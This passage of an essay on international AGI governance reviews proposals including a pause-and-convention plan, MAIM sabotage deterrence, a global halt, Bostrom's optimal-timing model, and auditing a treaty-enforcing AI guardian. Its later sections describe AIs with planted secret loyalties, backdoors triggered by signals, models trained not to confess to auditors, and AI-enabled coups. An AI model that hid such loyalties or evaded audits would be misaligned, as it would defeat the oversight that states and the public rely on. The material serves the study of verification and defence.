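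*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* defends a less centralised alternative, which would operate within a framework set by government and could add international agreements where feasible. The paper claims this alternative would be more practical than a project modelled on Intelsat, especially if AGI is near.

### One month to write the rules

A coalition that builds AGI together would need years of preparation. MacAskill's other proposal would leave development with the current developers and bring governments together at the critical moment. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), which Forethought published alongside the plan for a joint project, he suggests that the United States promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI passes an agreed threshold.

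A panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment and economic data to decide when that had happened. Ideally the moment would come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion was close, but early enough that other countries could still make threats that mattered. During the pause, the United States would host a convention. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and didn't try to steal models.

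The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on the problems that rapid progress would bring. These problems include how to divide the resources of space, who may own new weapons of mass destruction, how to protect democracy when soldiers and police are machines, and what rights digital beings should have. The delegates could extend the pause if a month proved too short, and they would have better AI to help them than negotiators have today.

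MacAskill thinks a month is short enough for the leading country to keep its lead. In return, that country would face less risk of theft, interrupted supplies or a pre-emptive attack. He concedes that the plan helps only if the explosion takes months or a few years, and only if the leader is more than a month ahead. A commenter worried that the panel might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that governments might wait for one that never came while smaller dangers built up. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would already make the panel's task hard in late 2026.

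The founding of the United Nations suggests that a month would be enough only for the last stage. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the UN Charter. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the American official Leo Pasvolsky began planning in 1939, and by the end of 1943 a State Department draft contained all the basic institutions. The main powers settled most of the rest at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. MacAskill expects much of the drafting for his convention to happen beforehand too. If so, most of the benefit would come from the preparation, which strengthens the case for what he calls the most compelling alternative, regulating as much as possible now.

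Enforcement is a harder problem. If the United States becomes overwhelmingly powerful soon after signing, nothing could force it to keep its word. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require further development to happen in an international project. The first reply relies on goodwill, and the second raises again the question of who controls the project.

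### Why states find it hard to bind themselves

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state would gain from making a binding promise but has no way to make one. Assadi explains it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* with two countries that agree on the odds of a war between them. If the first country has a 60% chance of winning, both would do better to avoid the war and give the first 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make the first country stronger, and it could later demand the rest.

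Assadi asks how humanity might avoid a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. One way is a world government, which he thinks could arise by consent or by conquest. National elites might gradually consent to give up power to international bodies. Those bodies now rely mostly on weak incentives such as aid and market access, and he argues that they would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. A new religion or ideology might also unite people. In the year 600, someone wondering who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Byzantium with Persia and missed Islam, which didn't exist yet.

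Uneven growth could lead to conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 15% during the industrial revolution, which means its economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, not to the "say, 95%" that Assadi suggests a similar acceleration might produce. Wealth may not be enough for conquest, though. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles could matter more for conquest than any growth rate.

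States might also cooperate closely without a world government, and Assadi thinks technology could help them do so. Rivals often fail to reach a bargain because neither can reveal its strength without weakening itself. For example, the United States can't easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day solve such problems. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader intends to carry out a threat.

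To make their commitments credible, countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. This works for fishing quotas or carbon emissions, but no deposit would deter a government that expected to control the world economy. Assadi also discusses Bostrom and Carl Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically.

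Each side might sabotage the shared AI. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked honest but let one side cheat. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead, which would have let a country get credit for dismantling fakes. Expert judges could read the whole program, but nobody can read a neural network that way. Assadi therefore doubts that advanced AIs will be able to prove their intentions to one another just by sharing their code. Much of this debate depends on the technical question of whether states could verify a shared AI by other means.

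### An AI with a narrow treaty mandate

If rival states could build an AI they all trusted, they wouldn't have to give it general authority. A treaty could list the few forbidden acts and specify what evidence the AI needs before it acts, what force it may use and who may stop it.

Who holds authority depends on who can stop the AI. If any great power can veto its actions, the AI can't enforce the treaty against the strongest states, a weakness the Security Council already has. If no one can stop it, the AI is a guardian with authority over the states. As a compromise, the AI could act on the treaty's standing orders unless a large majority of states voted to halt it. A government secretly developing a virus in a military laboratory couldn't block enforcement alone, but one whose vaccine plant was mistaken for a weapons laboratory could appeal to the other states before the AI cut off the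 plant's electricity.

This arrangement has a better way of correcting errors than a guardian that answers to nobody, and it might suit the obedient AIs that Herd expects companies to build first. It still requires alignment, because states keep authority over a superintelligence only as long as it obeys them. It also gives outvoted countries a reason for fear that a guardian with a fixed mandate would not, because a majority that can correct the AI's mandate can also widen it and use the AI against them. China might prefer rules that nobody can change to rules that a coalition of American allies can rewrite. Requiring China's consent to every change would meet that objection, but it would also let China block the correction of a real mistake.

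### The UN Charter, the Baruch Plan and Intelsat

States have tried before to place dangerous or valuable technology under shared authority. Fifty nations signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, and it took effect on 24 October. It required all members to provide troops when the Security Council asked, and the founders expected the UN to have a serious military force. Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider the Security Council veto close to inevitable, because the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have demanded one too. By 1948, Cold War hostility had left the committee meant to direct the force effectively defunct.

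The UN Charter has survived for eighty years almost unchanged, including some choices that could easily have gone differently. France has a permanent seat on the Security Council largely because Britain wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept it. This supports MacAskill and Hadshar's wish for an interim agreement, since founders who plan to revise their work later may never get the votes.

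The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for an authority that could override great powers. The United States proposed it in June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

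The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement in the Security Council. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's timeline wrongly records a Soviet veto on that date. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two sides had failed to agree on the order of steps, a commitment problem of the kind Assadi describes. The American sequence would have required Moscow to open its territory and forgo a bomb while its rival still had several. A coalition that built superintelligence first and promised to share control afterwards would be asking other states for similar trust.

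Intelsat was an international organisation that succeeded in building the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, but the most important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began that year, and the agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40% and took the management away from an American company. Intelsat lasted until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competitors.

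In Intelsat, the United States accepted a temporary majority despite its dominance and gave it up on schedule. But Intelsat never had to enforce anything against an unwilling great power. The Soviet Union stayed out, launched a small rival network in 1971 and lost little by doing so. Armed forces kept their own satellites. The United States also depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories. That gives its allies more bargaining power at the start.

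The renegotiation is the hardest part to repeat. In 1964 every party expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for early control, and its partners had little to lose by waiting. An intelligence explosion would widen the American lead in AI. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If superintelligence arrived within a year of AGI, the interim board would make the decisive choices, and the United States would be renegotiating its majority when it might no longer need Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chip factories.

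## The case for divided power, and the case for halting before superintelligence

A coalition whose strongest member no longer needs its partners could turn into rule by one country. Some writers conclude that no AI, state or alliance should hold the highest authority, and that safety has to come from powers that can check one another. They would object even to an aligned AI in that position, because nothing outside it could correct it. Others want governments to stop AI development before anyone can build a system strong enough to rule, mainly because nobody knows how to align one.

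### A world authority has no outside check

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states, even with the constant risk of war, to one state that had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a voluntary league of free states instead.

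An AI guardian might prevent the collapse that Kant expected of a world despotism, but leave the despotism in place. Large empires weakened at the edges because orders travelled slowly and distant governors followed their own interests. Copies of one AI could work everywhere at once towards the same goals, so Kant's reason for expecting collapse would no longer apply.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a modern version of the objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened from the top, not through popular revolt. In each country, a dictator died and his successors lost faith in the system, partly because they could see freer countries growing richer. The leaders of a world government would have no freer countries to see. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years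 and last at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one.

The gap between 0.1% and 25% overstates the effect of having a single government, because a totalitarian state could create that government by conquering every other country. The argument also fits a world government better than a guardian that only stops people from building doomsday weapons. Under such a guardian, countries could still differ, and their citizens could still compare them and leave. But nobody could compare the guardian with a rival, and it would never die and pass its power to a reformer.

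### Preventing any country's dominance

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also argues that no single country should dominate the world after AGI, because even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs human workers and soldiers.

A country might achieve dominance without attacking anybody. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so whoever first claimed the solar system's resources could outgrow everyone else. MacAskill would like treaties to delay such claims. He also suggests that America's democratic allies build more chip factories and data centres, which would give them bargaining power. As in his plan for a joint project, he wants other countries to receive a share of the benefits and a credible promise that their sovereignty is safe. He warns that some of these measures could backfire, for instance by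 contributing to an arms race.

MacAskill thinks sharing would serve American interests too, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options have the same expected size, so the argument works only if the last fifth of the pie is worth less than a fifth of its total value. That is plausible for wealth, but a government that mostly wants to be stronger than its rivals might value the last fifth more, because its rivals would otherwise have it.

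### Making defence easier than attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would protect divided power by changing which technologies people build first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can stay free, and he proposes to create the same advantage with technology. His programme, called d/acc for "defensive acceleration", would speed up work on air filters and other barriers to airborne disease, software with far fewer security holes, and tools that help people judge disputed claims. If defence became easy enough, many independent states could survive the spread of dangerous knowledge, and the main argument for a guardian would fail.

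Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at MIRI, are pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. This is a good objection to relying on vaccines, which take months to develop after a new pathogen appears. It is a weaker objection to air filters, which also work on new pathogens. But filters only help if people install them in most shared buildings before an attack, and no government has tried to do this nationwide.

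Besides defence, Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) suggests a fallback. If holding AI developers and users legally liable proves too weak, governments could require industrial AI chips to obtain weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could stop all the world's large AI systems together but couldn't switch off one country's and leave the others running. This is an ingenious way to make it possible to stop AI worldwide without giving anyone the power to rule, but it wouldn't help against a government that had secretly made its own chips.

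### Deterrence by sabotage

Defensive technology protects people from an attack, but it might not protect a country from a rival with superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose that states prevent rivals from gaining superintelligence by threatening to wreck one another's projects. They argue that China would have reason to stop an American project, because the Americans could use the AI to dominate China if they kept control of it, and it might kill everyone if they lost control. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

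They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. A state could respond to a threatening project in steps:

1. It spies on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. It secretly degrades the training run, for example by making chips fail more often.
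3. It openly attacks the data centre or its power plant with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs them.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Moving data centres underground would offer little protection, because hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage. Construction would also take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build underground, as the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance and allowing inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site complies. To keep terrorists out of the standoff, governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium.

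Buterin and the supporters of MAIM both want several centres of power, but their plans depend on nearly opposite conditions. Buterin's programme succeeds if defence becomes easier than attack. MAIM requires data centres to remain easy to attack, so a breakthrough in cybersecurity or missile defence could undermine it. One could consistently hope for strong defence against germs and weak defence of data centres, but it is harder to see how hospitals could get unhackable computers without AI companies getting them too.

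A serious difficulty for MAIM is deciding when to attack. A dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves imagine automated research compressing a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a spy agency two months late would miss 20 months' worth of progress at the old rate. They reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Inspections should help while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

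Quiet sabotage also may not deter anyone. Training runs are unpredictable, so a developer might mistake many cyberattacks for ordinary bugs. This makes sabotage less likely to start a war, but it also means a government that blames a bug won't know it has been warned. An open attack would be a clearer warning but would risk retaliation by a nuclear power. According to the proposal, physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and a well-understood escalation ladder would prevent misreadings. The Cold War offers some support for this, although several false alarms nearly caused a launch.

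Another problem, Barnett and Scher point out, is that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. States have much better hackers than terrorists do, so such a level of security may exist today, but AI could eliminate it by giving small groups the skills of a spy agency.

The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence fails in one important respect. A country that launches a nuclear first strike still faces retaliation under mutual assured destruction, but one that builds a superintelligence without being caught may never face it, because it can then defend itself. Deterrence under MAIM would therefore have to work every time until something replaced it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they say the standoff shouldn't last for decades.

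Deterrence would also rule out most ways of installing a guardian. A rival couldn't tell one country's guardian from a bid for dominance, so only a guardian that the major powers had agreed on beforehand could be installed.

### An off switch first, then a halt

Instead of threatening one another's projects, states could agree to stop them all. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI:

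- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it.
- **US National Project:** The American government races to superintelligence and takes control of AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies continue with little regulation, roughly as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** Countries keep AI progress slow through threats like those in MAIM.

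They rate each scenario for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The off switch would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger should support building one, because building it doesn't commit anybody to using it. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without risking catastrophe, which might take decades.

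The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the low risk of war under a halt seems optimistic. It is reasonable if every major power joins willingly. If one refuses or secretly continues, the others must either let it win the race or use force against a nuclear state. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly object that armies want the capabilities that would trigger a voluntary moratorium, such as hacking, and that a treaty without verification or a threat of force would be unenforceable.

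Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to answer the point about verification in MIRI's later draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, so that inspectors could check how they were used. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient, since better methods would let people build dangerous systems within the limit. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but admit that the political will didn't exist.

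Such a halt would limit sovereignty considerably. A country would have to admit inspectors to its data centres and forbid some of its scientists' research, and refusing to sign wouldn't exempt it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. To a state that wants superintelligence, this might feel much like living under a guardian. Under a halt, though, governments would decide whether to use force, and they could change their minds. The United States and China would also face only each other's power, with no authority above them both.

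### One laboratory, or closed gates

A halt could exempt a single institution. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else, allow narrow AI to continue and share the benefits. Research could proceed slowly in one very secure facility, without pressure from competitors. The proposal explicitly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

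MAGIC deals with the race but not with who would rule afterwards. MacAskill and Hadshar's warning that an AGI project could become a world government applies to it more than to almost any other plan, because its ban would remove every possible rival.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, opposes building even that laboratory for now. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he argues that humanity should not develop superhuman general-purpose AI until it knows how to do so safely. Governments would cap the computing power used to train or run any system. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) says the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on their own. An AI that designs drugs but can't do much else would remain legal, so people could still have many of the medical and economic benefits.

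Aguirre thinks a guardian is the wrong goal even in principle. He expects that people couldn't meaningfully control something much faster and more capable than themselves, so a government that built a superintelligence to gain power would lose power to it. If he is right, a treaty meant to keep states in charge of a superintelligence would fail too.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

People who die during a long halt miss any cures that superintelligence might have found, a loss that supporters of a halt rarely calculate. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. This departs from his earlier work, which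 gave future generations enormous weight, though he says only that the view is worth analysing.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit on x would be 33%.

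Waiting might make the launch safer, so the next model asks how long to wait. Suppose that the yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and that safety research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r. Bostrom finds that the best waiting time, starting from a launch risk of p₀, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is eight months. With a 50% risk, it is about nine years.

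The formula also implies that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that threshold is about 19%. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch. So this version of the model favours a launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. If research halved the risk every year, the threshold would be about 3%.

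Bostrom then divides the wait into two stages, before and after AGI exists. In the first, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, they can study AGI itself and use it to help them, so he expects rapid progress for some months and slower progress afterwards. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause in the second stage adds the most safety per year of waiting, and in his models the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases, it is worth speeding up the first stage to reach the more productive second stage sooner.

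He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, especially a tightly enforced global one, because no country would still be doing the work. The enforcers might also build a surveillance system that outlived its purpose. He prefers that a leading developer pause to work on safety, using up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

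### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most to counting only people alive today. Many of those people care about what happens after their deaths, and calculating their life expectancy leaves this out. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks it elitist to discuss such a gamble without mentioning consent, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree to it.

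The point about future generations seems decisive against setting policy by the model alone. Bostrom himself cites his 2003 result that, if future people count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. The consent argument is less clear-cut, because a majority vote for the gamble wouldn't remove the objection of those who voted against it, but halting would also impose deaths on people who hadn't agreed to wait.

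Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of people expected to die, which raises another problem. Under the simple model, it would then be better to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept that, which shows that people don't judge such choices by average life expectancy, even when only existing people are at stake.

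The results are also sensitive to assumptions about time and risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best waiting times. For a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait is zero again, and if extra years of life are worth less the more one has, it is about four years. These are all reasonable assumptions. The general advice to pause late is much more robust than any particular number because it depends mainly on the claim that safety research goes faster once AGI exists.

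### Shulman on early pauses

The researcher Carl Shulman gave similar advice but took future generations into account. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he would not have signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, although he would have supported a later statement on the risk of extinction. He argued that a few extra months matter most when AI is automating AI research, because progress is then fastest and the systems are strong enough to escape control or undermine nuclear deterrence. Clear evidence of such abilities, he thought, would also make politicians more willing to act.

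An early voluntary pause could make a later one harder. The companies most worried about safety would stop, and the least worried would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, it would lose some of the lead that might let it slow down at the critical moment. Shulman also thought that campaigning for an early pause would use up political support better directed at alignment research and government oversight. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

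That exception covers most of what MIRI now proposes. A late pause also requires preparation, since inspectors can't register the world's chips in the few weeks after an alarm. So someone who agrees with Shulman about timing has a good reason to support building an off switch early, even while opposing an early halt. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a halt now may no longer be early, because the stage at which Shulman thought a pause would be most valuable may already be starting.

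## Whether rival states could verify and accept the guardian

Inspectors enforcing a halt to AI development would look for chips, electricity use and large training runs, all of which leave physical traces. Before accepting a guardian, however, rival states would have to predict what an AI would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet. The government that built it might have prepared it to pass inspection, and might not know everything about it either.

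### Checking a state is easier than checking an AI

Most research on verification between states concerns what the states themselves do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how the American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement, assuming that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. The aim is to make cheating hard to hide, even if it remains possible.

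*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Some are security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If a violation had a 50% chance of escaping each layer (an invented figure) and the layers were fully independent, it would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But engineers still have to build and test many of the devices. The paper suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could push rivals into cooperating quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Even then, they might cooperate only if they could check on one another.

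Tracking chips and electricity use could show a guardian's founders that nobody was secretly building a competitor, but not that the guardian was impartial, because an impartial system and a treacherous one would use the same chips and amount of electricity.

### Verification is hardest when one side is ahead

Shulman discussed this harder problem in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks rivals will find it fairly easy to trust an AI's advice once AI science is textbook knowledge, because each country could then train its own system and ask it whether a proposed treaty was safe. If systems from many countries gave the same answer, people would have good reason to believe it, much as agreement among scientists of every religion gives people good reason to believe that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago.

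The early period is different, because one company or country may be well ahead. A government that has fallen behind can't properly assess the leader's AI with its own experts and weaker systems. The leader won't want to hand over the model for inspection, because its bargaining power comes from the model. Yet this is when the two sides most need a deal on safety standards and sharing the benefits.

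Rival states that know enough about AI to check the guardian thoroughly can probably build something similar, and then the guardian may be too weak to overrule them. But if one state is far enough ahead to build a guardian that nobody could resist, the others are least able to check it.

The best solution would be for states of roughly equal ability to build the guardian together and give it more computing power than any of them kept. They would have to finish before anyone gained a lead, and each would have to believe that the others weren't hiding a better system. The methods for verifying treaties would help them check for hidden systems.

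### Three ways to capture a guardian

Auditors would mainly be looking for a hidden loyalty, which according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* might be to a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. The paper reports a mild case of favouritism in a real product, in which a leading model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

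Some hidden loyalties are much more dangerous than others. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts them by how broadly they activate and how freely the AI chooses what to do. They range from a model that performs one fixed action when it meets one fixed signal to a model that judges for itself when and how to help the party it secretly serves. A guardian with the broad kind could enforce its mandate fairly for years, then betray everyone else to help that party in a single crisis.

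*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists hidden loyalties as one of three ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Part of the danger, which MacAskill sees even in democracies, is that leaders may no longer need soldiers and workers, who can refuse orders.

The most direct route is open obedience to a leader. Suppose a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots might then obey an illegal order. This could happen without anyone concealing anything, and even if the head of state had not planned a coup when buying the robots.

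A hidden loyalty could begin in a company whose AI systems do most of the research. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on, including to the systems the company eventually sold to the army. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had something much weaker. Davidson and colleagues think these routes would reinforce one another. For instance, people with exclusive access to the best AI could create loyalties that nobody else could detect.

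A guardian would be a far bigger prize than an army, because it could already overrule every government. If one state built a guardian that openly obeyed it, rival states wouldn't need an audit to know that they should resist. If somebody had given the guardian a hidden loyalty, the state's own leaders might be among the victims. An American president could sincerely promise Beijing that the guardian was neutral and be wrong, so Washington would have a selfish reason to welcome outside auditors.

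Even if the guardian were completely honest, its builders could have exclusive access to a stronger system in another data centre. An audit of the guardian would miss this, so auditors would have to inspect everything the builders owned.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that a single centralised project is especially hard to audit. If it is far ahead, outsiders lack the expertise to examine its systems, and its own audits are unreliable because the AIs doing them might share the hidden loyalty. Several projects of similar ability could use their AIs to monitor one another's systems. This advantage counts against a single multinational laboratory like MAGIC, even though one laboratory would make a race easier to prevent.

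### Why sharing the code and data is not enough

One proposal is for the builder to hand over everything, so that rivals could read the code, inspect the training data and retrain the model from scratch to confirm that they got the same result. Shulman called a similar suggestion from his interviewer too optimistic.

The rigged disarmament program showed that readable code can hide a flaw. If Windows contained a backdoor for American spies, Russian or Chinese experts might find it, but they couldn't prove that there were no others. Neural networks are harder still to check, because developers can train one to behave normally until it receives a signal that would never occur by chance. Retraining the model from the shared data would prove that the data produced it, but the new copy would also have any loyalty hidden in that data.

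Still, openness makes deception harder. A builder that hands over every version of the code and a record of every meeting would have to keep any lie consistent across all of them, and any inconsistency might expose it.

Auditors could also try to make a hidden loyalty harmless without finding it. Shulman's suggestions include further training that limits how the AI could act on such a loyalty, and having several systems vote. If the United States, China and India each built a system, and the guardian acted only when two of the three agreed, one disloyal system could neither start an attack nor block a justified one. This works only if the systems are separate. If all three countries had used the same AI to help with the research, it might have planted the same loyalty in all three systems. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several providers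 that don't all depend on one project.

### How well audits work so far

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a secret in a model and checking whether somebody else can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others, which gave 56 combinations (14 × 2 × 2).

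The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used another AI to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

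The agent's success rate varied widely around this average, depending on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less on models that had learned it from sample conversations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty would presumably choose the method that its own tests showed was hardest to detect.

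A clean audit at these success rates should reassure a rival only slightly. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an American guardian has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit would detect 58% of such loyalties and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 9.5%. The audit would need to detect about 96% of hidden loyalties to bring that estimate below 1%. Repeating the same audit wouldn't help much if it kept missing the same kind of loyalty.

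These figures probably understate what a great power could do, since it would have many human experts and much better AI than Haiku 4.5. But some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation, whereas a serious loyalty might stay hidden until a war. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A state that wanted to reject the guardian could use such a false alarm as an excuse.

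Access to the training data seems to make the biggest difference. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams with this access found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports a similar pattern for small models that secretly favoured one politician. Questioning the models rarely revealed the loyalty, although it worked better when auditors knew which politician was favoured. Checks of the training data could identify planted examples.

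That last result slightly favours rival states. Chinese auditors examining an American guardian would already know whose interests to test for first. They would be much less likely to suspect loyalty to an official or executive they had never heard of.

### What a joint audit would involve

Shulman wants people whom each side trusts to take part in creating, training or auditing the system, not just to read a report at the end. For AIs that serve as police or soldiers, he proposes that many parties study how different principles would work in practice and approve the final version by a large supermajority. Davidson and colleagues describe safeguards that an AI company could use against its own executives. Rival states could adapt them roughly as follows:

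1. The states agree on a public document that sets out how the guardian should behave, including when governments disagree about what the law requires.
2. Teams from different countries control different stages of the work, such as writing the rules, turning them into training data and training the model.
3. Several countries review all the code, its history and the records of any AI that helped.
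4. Each country's experts try to plant a loyalty themselves, to learn whether the other safeguards would catch it.
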